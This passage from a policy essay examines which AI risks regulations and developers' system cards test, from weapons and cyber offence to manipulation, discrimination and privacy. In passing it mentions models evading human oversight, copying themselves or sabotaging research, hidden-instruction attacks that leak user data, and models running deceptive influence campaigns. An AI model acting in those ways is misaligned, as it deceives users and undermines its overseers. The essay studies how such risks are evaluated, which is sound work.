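These tests show that it is possible to make a model's release depend on whether it produces discriminatory content. But a single score can hide failures concentrated in one risk. If the 300 questions that a model should refuse are spread evenly over the 17 political and discrimination risks, each risk gets about 18. The model may answer 15 of the 300, so it could pass even if it complied with nearly every request to insult people with a particular illness.

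The limit on refusals stops a company from blocking every question about politics, but it protects free expression less than it appears to, because the answers must also pass the content test. A chatbot that readily discusses China's political system, but always approvingly, would do well on both.

China's example shows that once a government requires a content test, it can add political questions without changing anything else. It is weaker evidence that a European list would end up the same way, because the Chinese government censored political speech long before it tested chatbots and didn't need a rule against discrimination to start doing so.

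#### Courts and defined rights

Defenders of wider lists reply that in Europe the law limits what a government can add. The nudification ban, for example, is narrow. In its recitals, the European Union accepts that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but argues that this is proportionate because the ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people, allows images made with consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards from makers of general tools. A judge can check each of these claims, which would be much harder with a ban on "harmful images".

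The EU's Court of Justice can also overrule the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act in its guidelines, including those on prohibited practices, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*. In 2014 the Court struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies store data about everyone's calls. In 2022 it upheld a copyright rule that can require platforms to filter uploads, but ruled that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. The same reasoning should apply if a law forces developers to make their models refuse requests.

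Court review offers incomplete protection. Cases take years, and they help only where judges are independent and there is a decision to review. If a company makes its model more cautious after a private conversation with a regulator, there may be no order for anyone to challenge, and users may never learn why the model stopped answering. Developers could make such changes visible by publishing how often each new version refuses lawful requests, broken down by political position.

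## How the list of risks shapes what is tested

Frontier developers test for more harms than the laws require, but how they use the results depends on the harm. A company may restrict who can use a model that does too well on a weapons test, whereas it usually just publishes the score of one that does badly on a bias test. The system cards that developers release with their models show how they handle the results for each harm.

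### Anthropic's tests, harm by harm

Anthropic released one model under two names on 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while only vetted people and organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1 directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair covers most of the harms discussed so far.

| Harm | Test reported? | Threshold? | Outside testers? | Can the result delay or restrict a release? |
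|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Yes, for chemical and biological weapons | Two levels | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the EU Code requires tiers | Yes, on safeguards | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, for sabotage and automated research | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes, in simulated influence campaigns | Two tiers | None credited | In principle |
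| Elections | Yes | None given | None credited | No rule given |
| Discrimination | Yes | None given | None credited | No rule given |
| Privacy | Only indirectly | None given | Yes, on attacks that steal data | No rule given |

To test for weapons risks, Anthropic had panels of experts and non-experts try to plan attacks with the model's help. In another test, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a language model specialist, spent 16 hours on a related defensive problem. The company also compared the model with 57 skilled people on an RNA design task. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22.

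Anthropic then had to decide whether Fable had reached either of two capability levels. A model at the lower level can significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a known weapon. A model at the higher level can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to make a new weapon. Anthropic treated Fable as having reached the lower level, so the model went on sale with real-time filters and controls on who can bypass them.

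The test for discrimination was BBQ, the set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. The model correctly declined to choose every time a question didn't contain enough information, and was right 89.9% of the time when it did. Its errors leaned very slightly against stereotypes. These are good scores, but Anthropic doesn't name a score that would have been bad enough to keep it from releasing the model.

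Privacy has no section of its own. Anthropic tested whether the model would help with surveillance, and an outside company, Gray Swan, tested whether hidden instructions could make it send a user's private data to an attacker. Developers evidently test privacy when the harm looks like a security breach. These tests would not detect a model that recites a stranger's home address from its training data.

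### Google and OpenAI

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) compares the model with Google's thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It also includes independent outside testing for the first three. Google deals with harms outside its Frontier Safety Framework through its other responsibility practices.

Crossing a risk threshold can change how a company releases a model. After OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, it planned to let a group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work first and then expand access for defenders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the general release on 3 September, describes much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

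| Harm | Does Google have a published threshold? | Does OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes, and Astra reached the highest level |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | No |
| Elections | Only as part of manipulation | No |
| Discrimination | No | No |
| Privacy | No | No |

The pattern extends beyond these three companies. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports capability tests for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and covers loss of control in a separate part. These are the EU Code's four compulsory risks, and xAI has signed the chapter that contains them.

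### Release-gating and report-only tests

The result of a release-gating test can delay or block a release, while a report-only test requires the company only to publish the score.

In practice, gates have mostly changed the terms of a release. Anthropic sold a restricted version of its model and OpenAI limited the most dangerous uses of Astra, but neither company withheld its model. The restrictions are still a serious consequence because filters annoy paying customers. Anthropic admits that its cyber filters block some harmless requests.

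A poor result on a report-only test can also lead to changes. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time when testers used it without added instructions. Anthropic revised the instructions in its own app before launch, where the figure was 94%. It encouraged other companies that build on the model to add similar safeguards, but they don't have to. The Code lists mental health as an example, not a compulsory risk, so Anthropic was largely free to decide that these steps were enough.

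Three weeks later, Anthropic released another model that had got worse on some report-only tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled long conversations about surveillance and influence operations less well than its predecessor. When tested as an agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. These regressions may have been small enough to accept, but Anthropic hasn't published a limit that outsiders could use to check that judgement.

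Thresholds leave plenty of room for judgement too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for Anthropic's November models and called the company's risk decisions "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thinks most of them are good but wants to know what score would have triggered the higher weapons level.

The sharpest disagreement is about automated research. Among other signs, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress because of AI. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation organisation METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the November models had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. They can at least argue about the same number, whereas critics have no number to hold the company to on BBQ.

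### What public benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks have nearly the opposite emphasis. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi and colleagues, 2025) matched 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks to the capabilities and propensities that the EU's rules treat as sources of systemic risk. A language model did the matching, and the researchers validated its classifications.

In the first version of the paper, 53.7% of the questions concerned a tendency to hallucinate, 28.9% discriminatory bias, 0.8% cyber offence and 0.4% loss of control. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

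The result for bias is uncertain because one large benchmark, BBQ, could account for nearly all of it. The share in the paper's first version amounts to about 56,000 questions, and BBQ alone has about 58,000. A revised version averages across benchmarks and counts only questions relevant to the rules. There, hallucination accounts for 61.6% and unreliable performance for 31.2%, which leaves about 7% for everything else, including bias. The gap on loss of control appears in both versions.

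The figure for hallucination probably overstates how many people set out to test for false statements. Almost any factual quiz can show whether a model makes things up, even if its writers only wanted to know how much chemistry the model had learned.

Benchmarks and developers focus on different risks partly because some risks take more work to test. A researcher can write a question about a forgetful pensioner in minutes and mark the answers automatically. To find out whether a model would evade oversight, testers have to build a simulated workplace with files, tools and a monitor, and watch what the model does. A count of questions could easily miss such a test because it consists of tasks. Secrecy is another reason, since publishing good questions about weapons could help an attacker, and a model might learn the answers in training.

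Developers therefore do much of their work on the compulsory risks in private. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to arguing that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although public benchmarks hardly covered the subject a year earlier. Public tests for bias already existed and were cheap to run, but developers still set no threshold for it.

### Public money and staff

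The EU's AI Office funds assessment of a wider range of risks than developers set gates for. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9,080,000 tender for outside help with assessing general-purpose models. The Office split the tender into six lots, five of them for particular kinds of risk.

| Lot | Approximate budget |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| Weapons | €1.8 million |
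| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million |
| Evaluation of AI agents | €1.1 million |

Under the official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors for the five risk lots have similar tasks, starting with workshops to model each risk. The weapons contractor will also brief the Commission on new models and incidents and try to break models' safeguards, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. According to its *AI safety project work* (2026), Technopolis Group is working on the lot for sociotechnical risks, which include bias, discrimination and threats to free speech or health.

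The sociotechnical lot has to cover several very different harms with about 13% of the total money, as much as manipulation gets alone. Despite its small budget, the lot is important because the Office is paying for ways to test harms that a developer may leave off its own list. If the contractors produce a good test for bias, officials will find it easier to challenge a company that leaves out discrimination.

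British spending may be larger. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, has considered spending £19.5 million on evaluations, research and studies with human participants. Its list of domains begins with chemistry and biology, followed by cyber misuse.

Staff may be scarcer than money. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Split equally, that would be nine people for each of the Code's four compulsory risks, but fewer than three for each of the 13 categories that Uuk and colleagues found in the literature. Each group would have to follow every major developer.

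#### What outside evaluators are asked to do

Outside testing also follows the list. Anthropic brings in external evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document that sets out how it meets California's law and the EU Code. Some of them test versions of the model without its harmlessness training. Their findings help the company assess its "systemic risk areas" and make launch decisions. METR, for example, examined automated research for the September model. Google had outsiders test Gemini 4 Argon for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks.

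Many outsiders also test for discrimination, and Reuel and colleagues found that they report on it in far more detail than developers do. But they mostly test models that have already been released. They have no agreed role in the decision to release a model, so even a careful study is finished too late to change that decision.

### Should only risks with mature tests be mandatory?

Some people would require companies to assess a risk only once good tests for it exist. An unreliable test can reassure people about a dangerous model or delay a harmless one, and a regulator can hardly punish a company for failing to measure a risk that nobody can measure. The drafters of the EU Code took testability into account in December 2024, when they asked whether anyone had shown how to test at least part of a risk.

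The final list doesn't follow this principle. It makes loss of control compulsory but not discrimination, even though researchers have tested for discrimination for years and *Bench-2-CoP* found almost no public tests for loss of control.

A defender of the principle can fairly argue that a mature test needs a result that supports a decision, as well as a large supply of questions. That standard would exclude bias, because nobody has agreed how much bias is too much, but it would also remove risks that almost everyone wants on the list. Anthropic concedes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has reached even the lower weapons level. It plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments that evade safety screening, because it increasingly doubts that a high score means the designs would work.

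Developers keep testing for weapons risks because the possible harm is so severe. That is a good reason, but it doesn't depend on how mature the tests are. If a company declines to set thresholds for bias because the science is unsettled, it is applying a standard that its weapons tests would probably also fail.

### Do tests mature because they are mandatory?

Supporters of a longer list reply that the principle gets cause and effect backwards, since companies develop tests for the risks they have to assess. Manipulation is the best case for checking this, because assessing it became compulsory while the tests were still crude.

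Anthropic's May 2025 system card already had a section on bias. Its section on agents covered computer use, hidden instructions and coding, but not influence campaigns. The EU Code became final that July. By September 2026, Anthropic was testing its models in simulated influence campaigns and had set two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in such a campaign. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, win people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

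Those thresholds appear in Anthropic's compliance framework but not among the areas covered by its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for its own purposes. California's law doesn't cover manipulation, so the EU Code is the most likely reason the thresholds exist.

Scores on the manipulation and bias tests have since come close to the maximum, which leaves little room to measure further progress. In September the model scored 29.5 out of 32 on a campaign to discourage voting and 28.5 on one to inflame social divisions. Several of Anthropic's models also score at or near 100% on the questions in BBQ, the bias test, that don't give enough information to answer. A developer has more reason to fix a test when a threshold depends on it. Anthropic is building a more realistic manipulation test, but it announced no replacement for BBQ.

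Google's record supports the same conclusion. Google added a manipulation threshold in September 2025, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes evaluations from its large study with human participants as the foundation for testing its models. In the Gemini 4 Argon report, manipulation takes up about 15 pages, compared with about 12 for weapons and 7 for cyberattacks. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but these suggest that manipulation was not a minor part of the testing.

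#### How far this evidence goes

Academic experiments on persuasion also multiplied in the same period, and models became capable enough to run a campaign, which gave developers a reason to test for it regardless of any law. OpenAI had tracked persuasion in 2023, before the Code existed. Weapons tests also advanced under companies' own policies before the EU or California required anything. Companies can therefore develop tests without a legal duty to do so, and their own commitment to act on the results may be enough.

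The framework OpenAI published for regulators is also evidence that a duty can fail. It sets no threshold for manipulation, even though OpenAI faces the same requirement as Anthropic and Google.

Making a test compulsory has not necessarily made its result decisive, either. The September scores were in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier, but the company called the result "inconclusive" because the test had reached its ceiling and because other copies of Claude had played the people being manipulated. Both reasons are sound. For weapons, however, Anthropic treats a model as having reached the lower level when it can't be sure.

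The difference may be justified, since a false alarm about manipulation has drawbacks but a missed weapons risk could kill thousands. Anthropic also reports that models with their normal training refused to run these campaigns, and that it is strengthening its safeguards. Even so, a threshold does little to constrain a company that can treat an uncertain result as a pass.

The manipulation case suggests that requiring developers to assess a risk gets most of them to build tests they might otherwise have put off, and to replace those tests when they stop being useful. The requirement doesn't guarantee that the tests will be good enough to base a release decision on.

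### Would a longer list make the tests shallower?

A longer list could turn serious tests into routine ones that a company could pass without learning much about its model. China's 2024 requirements, for example, named 31 risks and required at least 1,000 questions, or about 32 for each risk. If a model fails one in twenty questions on some subject, a set of 32 will miss the problem about 19% of the time.

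A long list also makes it easier for a company to hide a worrying result. If it reports good results for 20 harms and a worrying one for the twenty-first, readers and executives may not notice the worrying one. Few people can build a convincing weapons test, and a long list would waste their time on forms about harms that their model plainly doesn't increase.

A short list doesn't prevent shallow testing. Testing for discrimination isn't compulsory, and Anthropic's card still includes a bias test from 2021 on which its latest models score almost perfectly. Adding discrimination to the list wouldn't make that test shallower, and it might lead the company to run the paired-CV tests that outside researchers use.

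Developers also don't have to test every harm in the same depth. Anthropic already skips expensive studies with human participants for some models that don't advance the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its assessment. A developer could treat discrimination similarly by running a few thousand paired applications on each new model and investigating further only if the gap in outcomes had grown. This would work only if the company had to decide in advance how large a gap would require further investigation. Otherwise it could call a bad result inconclusive and report it deep in a long document.
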